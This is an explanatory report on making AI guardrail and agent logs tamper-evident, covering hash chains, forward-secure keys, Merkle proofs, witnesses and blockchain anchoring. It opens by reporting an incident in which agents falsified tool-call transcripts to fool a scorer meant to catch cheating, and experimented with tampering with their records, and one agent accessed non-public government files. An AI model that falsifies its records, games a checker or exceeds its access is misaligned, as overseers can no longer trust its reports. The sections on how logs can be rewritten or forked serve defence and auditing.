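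A record of 90% of the activity is enough for the main findings, because the missing tenth would hardly change the conclusion that hundreds of agents worked together. It is much weaker support for the claim that no agent erased records of its activity, because any erased records would be in the missing tenth. The losses also may not be random. Some agents crashed their own machines while experimenting with ways to tamper with their records, so the gaps could be concentrated in the transcripts most relevant to the erasure claim.

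At least 96 of the surviving transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and reject any success they had obtained by cheating, but OpenAI had no such scorer. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. More careful falsification would be harder to spot, but the investigators argue that if agents had moved on to serious tampering, some cases of intermediate severity should have turned up.

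The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 tool calls, and the investigators used these to check a method for estimating the rest. Their timeline is therefore approximate for individual actions. The investigators also don't know why a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or whether those agents would otherwise have succeeded in cheating.

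Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. This was one of the two models in the attack, where it accounted for about 5% of the agents. It overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart, invented differences between two datasets, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not notice it lying but say they might have missed it. Even a perfect log would not have resolved these doubts about the evaluator's own tool.

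*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the findings, reports that the investigators did not see agents successfully edit the authoritative transcripts. This key negative result is "scoped to Jul 7-13". Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls results of this kind "bounded findings". For example, if the reviewed logs show no bulk extraction of data, some data may still have left.

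### Breaches found months later

OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents within about a week. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that when an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, the agency responsible, Services Australia, didn't hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later. The UK AI Security Institute contained an incident in one of its own tests within an hour because its monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system.

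Anthropic, too, discovered only later that its models had been involved in breaches dating back to April. After a delay like that, what an investigator can learn depends partly on how long the company keeps its records. If it deletes transcripts after 60 days, an investigator in July can't learn much about April. If many people or agents can write to the machines that store them, the investigator also has to account for everyone who had access in between. The affected organisation may have no better records, since it had no reason to save logs from a day when it noticed nothing wrong.

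METR asked for a more regular process before it published its findings on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. Those researchers would still need records from the time of the incident, so the company would have to start keeping them before anyone knew there was something to investigate.

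## How do hash chains reveal edits?

A hash chain is a log in which each record includes the hash of the record before it. This makes changes to old records detectable, but only under certain conditions. The technique began as a way to prove when someone wrote a document.

### Linked timestamps

An inventor who may need to prove the date of an idea can keep a lab notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and leave none blank. Nobody can then insert a backdated entry, because there is no room for it, or remove a page without leaving signs. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for an equivalent for digital files, which people can change without leaving a physical trace.

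Haber and Stornetta imagined a service that receives hashes of documents from its clients and returns signed, dated certificates. The signature proves that the service issued the certificate, but the service could still agree with a client to sign a false date. They therefore made each certificate include the time, client and document hash from the previous request, plus a hash of the previous certificate's own link. To backdate a document to Monday, the service would have to include the document's hash in the next certificate issued that Monday, which another client already holds. The service also can't date a document forward to Friday, because a Friday certificate must contain details of requests that nobody has made yet.

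The service could still invent a chain of false certificates long enough that a challenger gives up before reaching a genuine client. The method therefore depends on certificates held by people outside the service's control. An ordinary guardrail log has no outside certificate holders because the operator keeps every record.

### A chain of four decisions

In a guardrail log, one formula links the records:

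h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(i) is the hash stored with record i. The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Since h(i) depends on h(i−1), which depends on h(i−2), each hash depends on every record up to that point. The latest hash is called the log's head.

The table shows the last four records of a log, with invented four-character hashes. Each record stores its own hash and the previous record's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising AI agents' tool calls, uses the same arrangement.

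| Record | Score and verdict | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,212 | 0.12, allow | 71c8 | 3fa1 |
| 48,213 | 0.91, block | 3fa1 | b72c |
| 48,214 | 0.05, allow | b72c | 08de |
| 48,215 | 0.33, allow | 08de | e619 (head) |

A verifier recomputes each record's hash and compares it with the stored one. It also checks that each record's "previous hash" matches the hash of the record before it, and that the sequence numbers have no gaps.

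Suppose someone changes the verdict in record 48,213, the blocked fraud request, from "block" to "allow". The record's recomputed hash is now 5d90, but the log still has b72c. The editor can correct the stored hash, but each correction causes a different check to fail:

| What the editor has changed so far | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The verdict in 48,213 | Own hash of 48,213: stored b72c, recomputed 5d90 |
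| Also the own hash of 48,213 | Link from 48,214: it names b72c, but 48,213 now has 5d90 |
| Also the previous hash in 48,214 | Own hash of 48,214: stored 08de, recomputed c3e4 |
| Also the own hash of 48,214 | Link from 48,215: it names 08de, but 48,214 now has c3e4 |
| Also both hashes in 48,215 | None, but the head is now 2a7b instead of e619 |

Under the verification steps in Sharif's draft format, a changed verdict would cause only one comparison to fail, because the later records still contain their original values. To hide the change, however, an editor would have to replace every later hash. The draft's claim that any modification to a record invalidates all later link values therefore describes the editor's task correctly, but not the verification result.

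If the editor deletes record 48,213 instead, the verifier finds a gap in the numbering and a link to a hash that no longer exists. The verifier in *aiAuthZ* reports the first break it finds and identifies it as a missing number, a wrong predecessor or a changed record.

### Recomputing the whole chain

Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole file can make all of these corrections. In the running example, someone who deletes the records of 80 missed requests can renumber the remaining 99,920 and recompute every hash in about a second on an ordinary laptop. The new chain is valid, and the auditor again measures a catch rate of 97.8%. Without a secret key or an outside copy of the head, a hash chain reveals an edit only if the editor fails to make these corrections.

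In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) describe their own guardrail, which screens plans for editing human genomes and allows, flags or refuses each one. It keeps a hash-chained log, but the same administrators control the log and the program that verifies it. The researchers acknowledge that the chain detects accidental corruption and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by an administrator. An auditor who had written down the original head, e619, would notice that it was now 2a7b.

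The last record in the chain, 48,215, is the easiest to alter because no later record includes its hash. An editor who changes it has only one hash to recompute. In Sharif's format, a record stores the previous record's hash but not its own, so changing the last record breaks no link, and only the optional signature would reveal the change.

Removing the last records is just as easy. If someone deletes records 48,214 and 48,215, the log ends at 48,213 and every remaining check passes. As Ali and colleagues explain, any opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A verifier needs the expected head or the number of records to tell a truncated log from a complete one. Ma and Tsudik note in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that an intruder wants to delete the most recent records because they cover the moments before the break-in.

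Sharif's draft recommends ending each session with a closing record that contains the number of records and a hash of all the links. If someone cuts off the end of the file, the missing closing record reveals the cut. But someone who can recompute an unsigned chain can also write a new closing record.

### Keys that the machine destroys

A message authentication code on each record can prevent this recomputation, because someone without the secret key can't produce valid codes for altered records. But the machine needs the key to write new records, so an intruder who takes it over gets the key and can rewrite the log from the beginning. To prevent this, the machine must no longer hold the keys that protect its old records. A log has forward integrity if an attacker who takes over the machine can't change records written before the takeover without being detected.

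*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a practical scheme with this property. One machine writes the log, and a trusted machine elsewhere communicates with it only occasionally. Schneier and Kelsey call the logging machine "untrusted" because someone might take it over, although they expect it to behave correctly until then.

Before logging begins, the logging machine generates a random secret, A(0), and sends it in encrypted form to the trusted machine. The trusted machine confirms receipt, so an intruder cannot later delete the whole log and claim that it never existed. The logging machine then takes these steps for each record j:

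1. It derives an encryption key from A(j) and the record's type, and encrypts the contents of the record.
2. It computes the chain value Y(j) = hash(Y(j−1), encrypted contents, record type).
3. It computes the code Z(j) = MAC(Y(j)) under the authentication key A(j).
4. It writes the type, the encrypted contents, Y(j) and Z(j) to the log.
5. It computes the next key, A(j+1) = hash("Increment Hash", A(j)), and permanently destroys A(j) and the encryption key.

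The second step is an ordinary hash chain, which anyone can recompute. The third ties each chain value to a secret key, and the fifth deletes that key so that a later intruder can't steal it. The fixed text "Increment Hash" keeps the calculation of A(j+1) separate from the calculation of the encryption key. Nobody can feasibly reverse a hash function, so A(j+1) does not reveal A(j).

The trusted machine has A(0), so it can compute every later key. To check record 50, it applies the key-replacement step 50 times, computes the code for Y(50) under A(50), and compares the result with Z(50). *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes the need to derive every earlier key as a practical limitation. A server can reach record 48,213 in a fraction of a second, so this matters more for very large logs.

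The trusted machine can also give an auditor the encryption keys for some types of record, such as the fraud guardrail's decisions, while withholding the authentication keys. The auditor can then read those records but cannot forge valid replacements.

### A takeover after record 50

Suppose an intruder takes over the logging machine just after it has written record 50 and replaced the key. The intruder finds the current key, A(51), and the encrypted records with their Y and Z values. From A(51) they can compute A(52) and every later key, but not A(50) or any earlier key. They also can't read the old records, because the encryption keys were derived from authentication keys that have been destroyed.

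If the intruder replaces record 20, they can recompute the chain values Y(20) to Y(50) because this requires no secret. But they can't compute the matching codes, Z(20) to Z(50), which require the keys A(20) to A(50) that the logging machine no longer has. When the trusted machine derives A(20) and checks Z(20), it finds the mismatch.

Schneier and Kelsey mention in a footnote that an intruder who breaks in before the machine replaces the key will learn A(50) and can alter record 50 itself.

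The trusted machine also has to check every code. Schneier and Kelsey treat a correct code on one chain value as authenticating all the earlier records, and in their protocol an auditor asks the trusted machine to check only the last code. Ma and Tsudik show how an intruder can exploit this. The intruder changes record 20, recomputes the chain values, leaves the old codes in place, and writes record 51 with a valid code under A(51). The chain is now consistent and its last code is correct, so the auditor sees nothing wrong. The trusted machine detects the change only when it receives the whole log and checks each code.

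Deleting records from the end is harder to detect. If the intruder removes records 41 to 50, records 0 to 40 still pass every check. The intruder can't write a new record 41 without A(41), so the log has to stop at record 40. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme ends a log with a special closing record, which an intruder can't forge at an earlier position. A missing closing record is therefore suspicious, but it can also result from an ordinary crash. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) shows that a verifier who has only the secret key cannot defend against an attacker who adaptively exploits crashes, unless the system meets further assumptions.

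Ma and Tsudik's solution combines the codes of all records into one running code. After each record, the machine updates the running code and erases both its previous value and the record's individual code. An intruder who wants to cut the log back to record 40 would need the running code from just after that record was written, which the machine has erased. An old backup containing that value could defeat this protection, so the operator has to control copies of the running code as well as the log.

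The running code also saves space. A separate hash and code for each record take at least 64 bytes, or 6.4 megabytes for 100,000 records, whereas Ma and Tsudik's shared-key version needs only two codes for the entire log. But a failed check shows only that the log has changed, not which record. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents Nitro, a newer system that also combines key replacement with aggregated codes and, according to the paper, fully prevents this kind of deletion.

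### What forward integrity leaves unprotected

Schneier and Kelsey set out three limits of any such scheme.

No security measure can protect records written after the takeover, because from record 51 onwards the machine writes whatever the intruder wants. The evaluator may not know when the takeover happened, since a careful intruder can leave no sign of it or fake the signs of an attack hours after the real one. A log with valid codes up to record 90 could therefore be genuine up to record 90 or only up to record 50.

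Cryptography also cannot prevent deletion. Only write-once storage, such as a paper printout, would stop an intruder from erasing the entire file. The codes let the trusted machine detect the loss, provided the logging machine eventually communicates with it.

The scheme is unnecessary if the logging machine has a constant, fast and reliable channel to the trusted machine, because it can send each record as soon as it writes it. Many guardrails run in data centres with such a connection, where sending the records is simpler. Key replacement is more useful when a guardrail runs on a device that is often offline, or when the receiving system is down and records build up locally. Schneier and Kelsey describe a trade-off in which a machine that attackers are likely to take over often should also send its records often.

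A more serious problem for an outside evaluator is that the scheme assumes the logging machine was trustworthy when it started and destroyed its old keys. The operator controls that machine from the beginning, so it can save a copy of A(0). It can then rewrite any record on the logging machine and produce valid codes, even if an independent organisation runs the trusted machine. Forward integrity therefore protects an honest operator's log from later intruders, but does little to help an evaluator detect changes made by the operator itself.

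Software may fail to destroy a key completely even when it is written to do so. According to the documentation for waxseal, an open-source logging library for AI agents that replaces keys this way, Python programs cannot wipe a key from memory. A valid chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, as Zhao points out.

### Who can check the log

In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, an auditor who received A(0) could write an entirely false log with valid codes. The auditor therefore has to ask the trusted machine for the result, so the machine must be available and everyone must trust it. *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) gives the example of a public company's accounts, which current and future shareholders may need to verify. A guardrail log that regulators, customers and researchers all want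 to check raises the same difficulty.

Digital signatures let someone verify a log with only the public key, without the key that signs it. In *Logcrypt*, Holt and Seamons (2005) showed how to separate log creation from verification this way while still protecting records written before an intruder takes over the system. The signing key still has to change over time, or the intruder could alter old records and re-sign them.

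Ma and Tsudik's second design combines a changing signing key with one running signature for the whole log. They compared their two designs with earlier ones:

| | Schneier and Kelsey | Ma and Tsudik, shared key | Holt and Seamons | Ma and Tsudik, signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can verify | The trusted machine, or an auditor with its help | Anyone given the secret key | Anyone | Anyone |
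| Detects records cut from the end | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prevents delayed detection | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Works without an online trusted machine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Detection can still be delayed in the shared-key design because an auditor who holds one key can alter the log and deceive other auditors. The trusted machine has a second code made with a different key, so it will discover the change, but only when it checks the closed log.

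Signatures take more computing time. Ma and Tsudik tested three versions on a 1.73 GHz laptop. The fastest needed 5.55 milliseconds to sign a record and replace the key, and the slowest needed 30. Verifying 10,000 records took 21 seconds with the fastest version and 331 with the slowest. At the fastest version's rates, signing all 100,000 records in the running example would take about nine minutes, and verifying them about three and a half. That is little time for most guardrail logs, and current hardware is faster, but signing and verifying could still be a burden for small devices or for operators with billions of records.

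Later designs reduce the burden on either the logging machine or the verifier but increase it on the other. The schemes in *BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) let the logging machine sign records with little computation. LogFAS, from the same researchers' paper on compromise-resilient logging, reduces the computation needed for verification, because the number of demanding operations stays constant however long the log is. But the logging machine has to store key material prepared in advance for every record it may write.

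### One exact form for each record

A hash function works on bytes, so two copies of a record with the same meaning can have different hashes. JSON, a common text format for structured data, allows a program to write the score before or after the verdict, add spaces, or write 0.91 as 0.910. If the software saves a record in one form and a verifier reconstructs it in another, the hashes won't match and the verifier will wrongly report an alteration.

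Canonical serialisation solves this by always writing the same record as the same bytes. Sharif's draft requires a published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which fixes the field order, spacing and number format. The draft forbids other schemes because two programs with different rules would compute different hashes for the same log.

The opposite mistake, giving two different records the same hash, is more dangerous. This can happen when a program joins fields without marking where each one ends. Guardrail version 4.2 with policy 17 becomes "4.217", and so does version 4.21 with policy 7, so an editor could swap one for the other without changing the hash. Including field names and separators, or the length of each field, prevents this.

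Even with a canonical form, a software update can cause false alarms. Suppose an operator adds a policy-version field to its records, and the new verifier inserts an empty policy version into every old record before hashing it. Every old record then fails verification, although nobody has changed the log. According to waxseal's developer, every historical record in a production system failed this way after someone added fields to the hash. The developer doesn't name the system and is promoting a library that addresses the problem, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce.

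The developer describes a second incident, from August 2026, in which a release of a tool that stores memory for AI agents accidentally included a change to its database format. After the tool's developers reversed the change, the restored program would not open the newer database. The only way around the error was to switch off the safety check altogether.

To avoid such failures, waxseal labels each record with a fingerprint of the format used to hash it. Old records keep their old label, so a newer verifier can apply the right rules. If the label is unknown, the verifier reports the record as "unverifiable" instead of "tampered". However, in waxseal's published order of checks, the verifier looks for an unknown label before it tests the record's own hash. It appears that someone could alter a record, give it an unknown label, leave the stored hashes alone, and get the milder result. An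 evaluator should therefore treat an unverifiable record as an open question and obtain a verifier that supports the format.

Several servers writing to one log can also break a chain by accident. If two servers both read e619 as the latest hash and each append a record, both records contain the same previous hash, so at least one link will fail. In waxseal, a lock makes reading the latest hash and appending a record a single operation, so the second server has to wait. Sharif's draft requires parallel tasks to keep separate chains.

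Crashes and damaged storage can break a chain too. The draft lists both alongside deliberate tampering, but under its verification procedure, the checker flags any mismatch as "tampered". A mismatch proves only that the current bytes differ from those the software originally hashed. To find the cause, an investigator needs other evidence, such as a crash report from the same minute, the software's update history, or an older copy of the record.

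## How do outside witnesses stop an operator from keeping two versions?

An operator can keep two internally valid hash-chained logs of the same events and show them to different people. This is called a fork. In the running example, the safety team might work from a version with all 100,000 records, including the 100 misses, while the auditor gets a version without the records of 80 misses. The operator has renumbered the remaining 99,920 records and recomputed every hash. In each version, the stored hashes match the records, the links match, and the numbering has no gaps. The operator holds the signing key, so it can sign both.

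Checking a single version can't reveal a fork, because the check only compares parts of that version with each other. The two versions have different heads, so the safety team and the auditor could find the fork by comparing two short strings. But neither has an obvious reason to contact the other, and the comparison is harder if they look at different times. If the safety team noted the head on Monday and the auditor noted it on Friday, the heads would differ even if the log had never forked. To show that Friday's log extends Monday's, the operator would have to hand over every record written in between, unless the log uses a Merkle tree, which allows a much shorter proof.

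### Proving that a record is in the log

A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes whose top hash, the root, commits to every record beneath it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162* (2021), give exact rules for building one. The software hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. This is the tree for a log of eight decision records, where H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 together:

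```
                      root R8
                /                 \
           H1234                   H5678
          /     \                 /     \
       H12       H34           H56       H78
      /   \     /   \         /   \     /   \
     H1   H2   H3   H4       H5   H6   H7   H8
```

The rules require one marker in front of a record and a different marker in front of a pair of hashes before either is hashed. Without the markers, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

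Suppose record 3 is the blocked fraud request, and an auditor who holds the root R8 wants to know whether that record is in the log. The operator sends record 3 and three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The auditor then takes these steps:

1. Hash record 3 to get H3.
2. Hash H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. Hash H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. Hash H1234 with H5678 and compare the result with R8.

This is an inclusion proof, which the auditor can check without seeing the other seven records. If the operator had changed the verdict in record 3 from "block" to "allow", H3 and every hash above it would be different. To still reach R8, the operator would have to find substitute hashes that give the same root, which is computationally infeasible.

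Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 100,000 records needs about 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 AI agent actions. With a hash chain, checking record 48,213 against the head of a 100,000-record log would require all 51,787 later records.

An inclusion proof connects a record to only one root. If an operator forks the log, each version has its own root, and the operator can produce valid inclusion proofs for all the records in each version.

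### Proving that the log has only grown

Suppose the auditor saved the root R6 when the log had six records. At that point the tree was incomplete, and R6 was the hash of H1234 and H56. The log now has eight records, and the operator claims that it has only added to the end. It sends H1234, H56 and H78, and the auditor makes two calculations:

1. Hash H1234 with H56 and compare the result with the saved root, R6.
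2. Hash H56 with H78 to get H5678, then hash H1234 with H5678 and compare the result with the new root, R8.

H1234 and H56 appear in both calculations, so the first six records must be the same in both logs. This is a consistency proof. If the operator had deleted record 3 after the auditor saved R6, the first four records in the new tree would be 1, 2, 4 and 5. Their combined hash would differ from H1234, so no single value could satisfy both calculations.

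The safety team can give the auditor its root from Monday, and the auditor can ask the operator for a consistency proof, which shows that Friday's log extends Monday's. For 100,000 records, the proof needs at most 18 hashes. If the operator gave the team and the auditor different versions of Monday's records, it cannot supply the proof. If it signed two different roots for the same number of records, the signatures are evidence that it kept two versions.

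Both proofs depend on a root that the operator cannot replace. Zhang's system uses a Merkle tree, but Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer can rebuild the whole tree. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide for people who build such logs, therefore tells readers of a log to keep their own copies of old roots.

### A log that nobody audits

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), developed the kind of tree that later public logs use. They assumed an untrusted organisation that writes and signs the log, programs that submit events to it, and auditors, at least one of whom cannot be corrupted. In a test log of 80 million events, their prototype could prove that a randomly chosen event was present with about 3 KB of data. A hash chain might need an 800 MB trace, with 40 million hashes on average. The prototype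 added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so the 100,000 records in the running example would take about a minute. Most of that time went to creating signatures, and moving this work to other machines raised the rate to 10,500 events a second.

The size of the proof matters because somebody has to request it. Crosby and Wallach point out that if a log's operator knows nobody will audit a particular root, it can alter the events under that root undetected. By their definition, such a log is not tamper-evident, whatever data structure it uses, so an operator gains very little by installing a Merkle tree if it never gives anyone a root.

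Auditors need to check only some of the roots, as long as the operator cannot predict which ones. For example, if an auditor checks a random 5% of roots, an operator that tampers with one root has a 95% chance of escaping, but an operator that tampers with 50 has only an 8% chance. Crosby and Wallach also want the programs that submit events to send auditors each root as soon as they receive it. Otherwise a program could later help the operator change the events it had submitted.

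Their tree can also prove that the answer to a search is complete. Each hash can carry a summary of the records beneath it, such as the highest guardrail score. If an auditor asks for every record with a score above 0.60, the operator returns those records and a summary for each branch it left out. The auditor can then check that no omitted branch has a score above 0.60. This would be useful for finding near misses in a large log. But the operator has to choose what to summarize when it creates the log, and the proof covers only records that are in it.

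### What Certificate Transparency adds

The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, a system for checking website certificates. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. In 2011, attackers compromised an authority called DigiNotar and used it to issue malicious certificates. The following year, engineers at Google proposed a standard for public certificate logs.

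An authority submits each certificate to a log, and the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed period, currently up to 24 hours. Major browsers require certificates to come with such promises. Independent monitors read the new entries, recompute the root and request consistency proofs. The bank, or a monitor working for it, can then notice a certificate the bank never requested. An authority can still issue a bad certificate, but the logs make it hard to use one in secret for long.

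Guardrail logs are harder to monitor in this way. Their records describe private requests, so an operator would normally publish only the roots, which reveal practically nothing about the records. The bank also has a strong interest in finding a false certificate, and a guardrail log may have no reader with a similar interest. An operator could give each user the record of their own request as a receipt, and users could later ask for inclusion proofs. But someone who made a harmful request and got what they wanted has little reason to check whether the record still exists, and those are the records a dishonest operator would want to delete.

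Certificate logs can also fork, meaning that a dishonest operator can show different versions to different readers. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and say that readers must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. They mention a remedy called gossip, in which readers compare the roots they have received, but leave its design to others. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system for recording AI agent runs that uses outside witnesses to fill this gap.

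### What a witness checks

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that stores or countersigns roots. The operator sends the witness its latest signed root, the number of records, and a consistency proof from the last root the witness signed. The witness checks the proof and adds its signature only if the new log extends the old one. Readers refuse any root that lacks the witness's signature.

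Suppose a witness has countersigned the root of the full 100,000-record log. The operator deletes the 80 records, adds new ones until the altered log is longer than the original, and sends the new root to the same witness. The operator cannot produce a consistency proof, so the witness refuses to sign. The witness never sees a decision record and needs to store only one root and one size for each log.

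According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but detecting a fork reliably takes several. If the auditor relies on one witness and the safety team on another, the operator can send each witness a different version, and neither will see anything wrong. Readers need to share witnesses or compare what their witnesses signed.

A common solution is to require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses on an agreed list. Suppose there are five witnesses and every reader requires three signatures. Two versions need six signatures, so at least one witness must sign both. An honest witness will refuse, but a single dishonest one can make the fork possible by signing both. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses must sign both versions, so a fork needs three dishonest witnesses. But the operator then cannot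 get a root accepted if two witnesses are offline.

This calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent. Transparency.dev describes a network of 15 hardware witnesses with different custodians, all operated by TrustFabric, a team at Google, and counts them as one "reputational unit". An evaluator should probably count them as one too. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed protocol for recording AI decisions, warns that witnesses can collude with an operator or sign conflicting heads, and that a witness accepted as independent may still be dishonest.

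Witnesses do not check whether the records are true or sensible, so someone else has to read them. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* calls these logs "useless without monitoring". Its example is a server that gives out people's encryption keys. The server's operator both writes and keeps the log, as a guardrail's operator does. Adding the log, the monitoring tools and some privacy protection took fewer than 500 lines of code.

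Valsorda's first version had a gap that would affect guardrail logs too. The server could show a monitor an old root that was genuine but did not cover the latest entries. The fix was to check the time on the witnesses' signatures and reject roots that were too old.

### Whom an evaluator has to trust

Placing a root where the operator cannot later change it is called anchoring, and a witness is only one way to do it. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements, each of which requires trust in a different party:

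| Arrangement | What the operator does with each root | Whom an evaluator must trust | Who can verify a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | Keeps it | The operator | The operator |
| Signed digest | Has it signed and gives out copies | Whoever holds the signing key | Anyone with the public key |
| Transparency log | Submits it to an append-only log run by someone else | That log's operator, or its witnesses | Anyone with the proof |
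| Timestamp authority | Gets a signed statement of the time | The authority | Anyone with the authority's certificate |
| Public blockchain | Writes it to the chain | No single party, but the chain must keep running and not reverse old entries | Anyone with the record and its proof |

A signed digest helps if the evaluator received it before the log was altered and kept it. If nobody kept the old digest, an operator that holds the signing key can alter the log and sign a new one. Amazon provides digests for its customers' cloud logs. These are useful if the customer is the suspect but, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, much less useful if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

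A timestamp authority prevents an operator from backdating a log. The operator sends the authority a root, and the authority signs the root together with the current time and returns it. If the operator deletes 80 records in April, it cannot get a March timestamp for the altered log. But the authority does not compare the roots it receives, so an operator that prepared two versions in March could get a valid timestamp for each. The evaluator also needs to know that the operator produced only one series of roots.

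In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) describes a system that would timestamp the roots of a log of permitted, denied and escalated AI agent actions. Racioppi acknowledges that a dishonest operator could suppress records before they reach a timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals or countersignatures. Racioppi plans to test the system but reports no measurements.

### The case for and against a blockchain

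A public blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain and anyone can read. Its main advantage is that the parties to a dispute don't have to agree on a witness beforehand. Bindschaedler and colleagues give the example of two companies whose agents worked together and caused harm. Each company has a log, and neither trusts the other's servers. If both had written their roots to a public chain, an outsider could check the records against those roots without relying on either company. The roots would also remain available if one company went bankrupt.

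But a chain stores only the root. If the operator loses or withholds the records, the root proves only that some log existed. The evaluator must also know which account on the chain belongs to the operator. Otherwise, the operator could write two series of roots from two accounts and present whichever suited it. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the operator publishes its account in advance. If it later writes a conflicting root from that account, the earlier root counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

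Blockchains also have fees and outages. Many of the cheaper chains rely on a single company to order transactions. If that company's system fails, new roots can be delayed, although users may have a slower way to submit them.

The case for a blockchain is weak for most guardrail logs because the parties can usually agree on a witness in advance. An auditor normally has a contract with the operator, and a regulator can name the witness it will accept. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a transparency log or a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler in such cases, and that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for an operator's internal audits. A blockchain makes more sense for disputes between organisations that had no earlier agreement.

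### Testing the layers on an AI agent's log

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype in about 1,500 lines of Python to test how much each layer of protection contributes. They ran it in five configurations, each adding to the one before. The first wrote plain JSON. The second gave every event structured fields in a compact format, the third linked the events in a hash chain, and the fourth put each batch of 100 events in a Merkle tree. The fifth anchored the root of each tree on a blockchain.

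A program generated a log of 10,000 events from an imaginary AI agent. The researchers then tampered with the log at ten positions by editing, deleting or reordering events, or by forking the log. Eight positions were spread through the log, and the other two were its last two events.

| | Plain JSON | + structured fields | + hash chain | + Merkle batches | + anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
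| Edits detected | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletions detected | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorderings detected | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forks detected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Median time per event (microseconds) | 20.3 | 6.0 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 47.6 |
| Bytes per event | 272 | 476 | 477 | 512 | 512 |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain's 90% means it detected changes at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed a change to the final event because no later record exists to expose it. The percentage depends on which positions the researchers picked. Testing all 10,000 positions would have given 99.99%, and testing only the last would have given 0%.

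The 100% result for Merkle batches assumes an attacker who changes an event but leaves the batch's stored root alone. An attacker who controls the machine can recompute the tree and replace the root, just as they can recompute a hash chain. The paper's threat model requires some protection outside the machine, such as anchored roots or another copy of the log, but the fourth configuration has no anchor. Its result shows that Merkle batches catch an edit to the last event when the attacker doesn't also replace the root. They would catch an attacker who does replace it only if the original roots were already stored out of the attacker's reach.

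The final event was also in a finished batch because 10,000 is a multiple of 100. In a log that is still growing, up to 99 of the latest events may not have a root yet.

To test forks, the researchers anchored the roots of one version and compared them with the roots of the other. They found a mismatch at all ten positions, as expected, since different records produce different roots. The test confirms that the software compares roots correctly. It does not cover cases where an operator anchors both versions under different accounts or an evaluator never looks up the anchor.

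The overhead per event is small. The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than plain JSON. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes the totals as what the system "adds". At 512 bytes each, the records in the running example would take up 51 MB. About one event in a hundred takes around 30 milliseconds, because it completes a batch and the machine has to prepare and sign the transaction that carries the root. An operator could do this in the background so that users don't have to wait.

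All these figures come from one computer and mostly from artificial events. This has little effect on the results for detecting changes, because altering a record changes its hash whatever the record contains. The speed and storage figures are less certain to carry over, since they depend on how long the records are. In a replay of 38 events from five recordings of a real coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event, but that sample is too small to show much about a busy guardrail.

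The study compared blockchain anchoring with no anchoring. It did not test signed digests, a transparency log or a timestamp authority, so it provides no experimental evidence that a blockchain works better than these.

### The guardrail search

The same study is the source of the earlier result that structured fields make guardrail decisions much easier to find. The researchers planted a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in a document the agent reads, and looked for the guardrail check on the resulting action. When they searched the text of the plain log for two terms associated with guardrails, they got 79 events, only one of which was correct, for a precision of 0.013. A search on the structured field for the guardrail's rule returned only the correct event, for a precision of 1.0.

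The comparison is weak because the baseline is a simple text search, and few investigators would rely on that alone. Ordinary logging software can already filter events by field, and a more specific search term might have removed many of the 78 irrelevant matches. The researchers also wrote the incidents and the questions themselves. They acknowledge that the baseline is not a mature audit system and that the result partly reflects the search method.

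The improvement also appeared in the second configuration, before the researchers added any hashes. It is a good reason to record guardrail decisions in separate fields, but it doesn't show that the log is protected from tampering, because anyone with access might still be able to rewrite searchable records.

### How often to anchor

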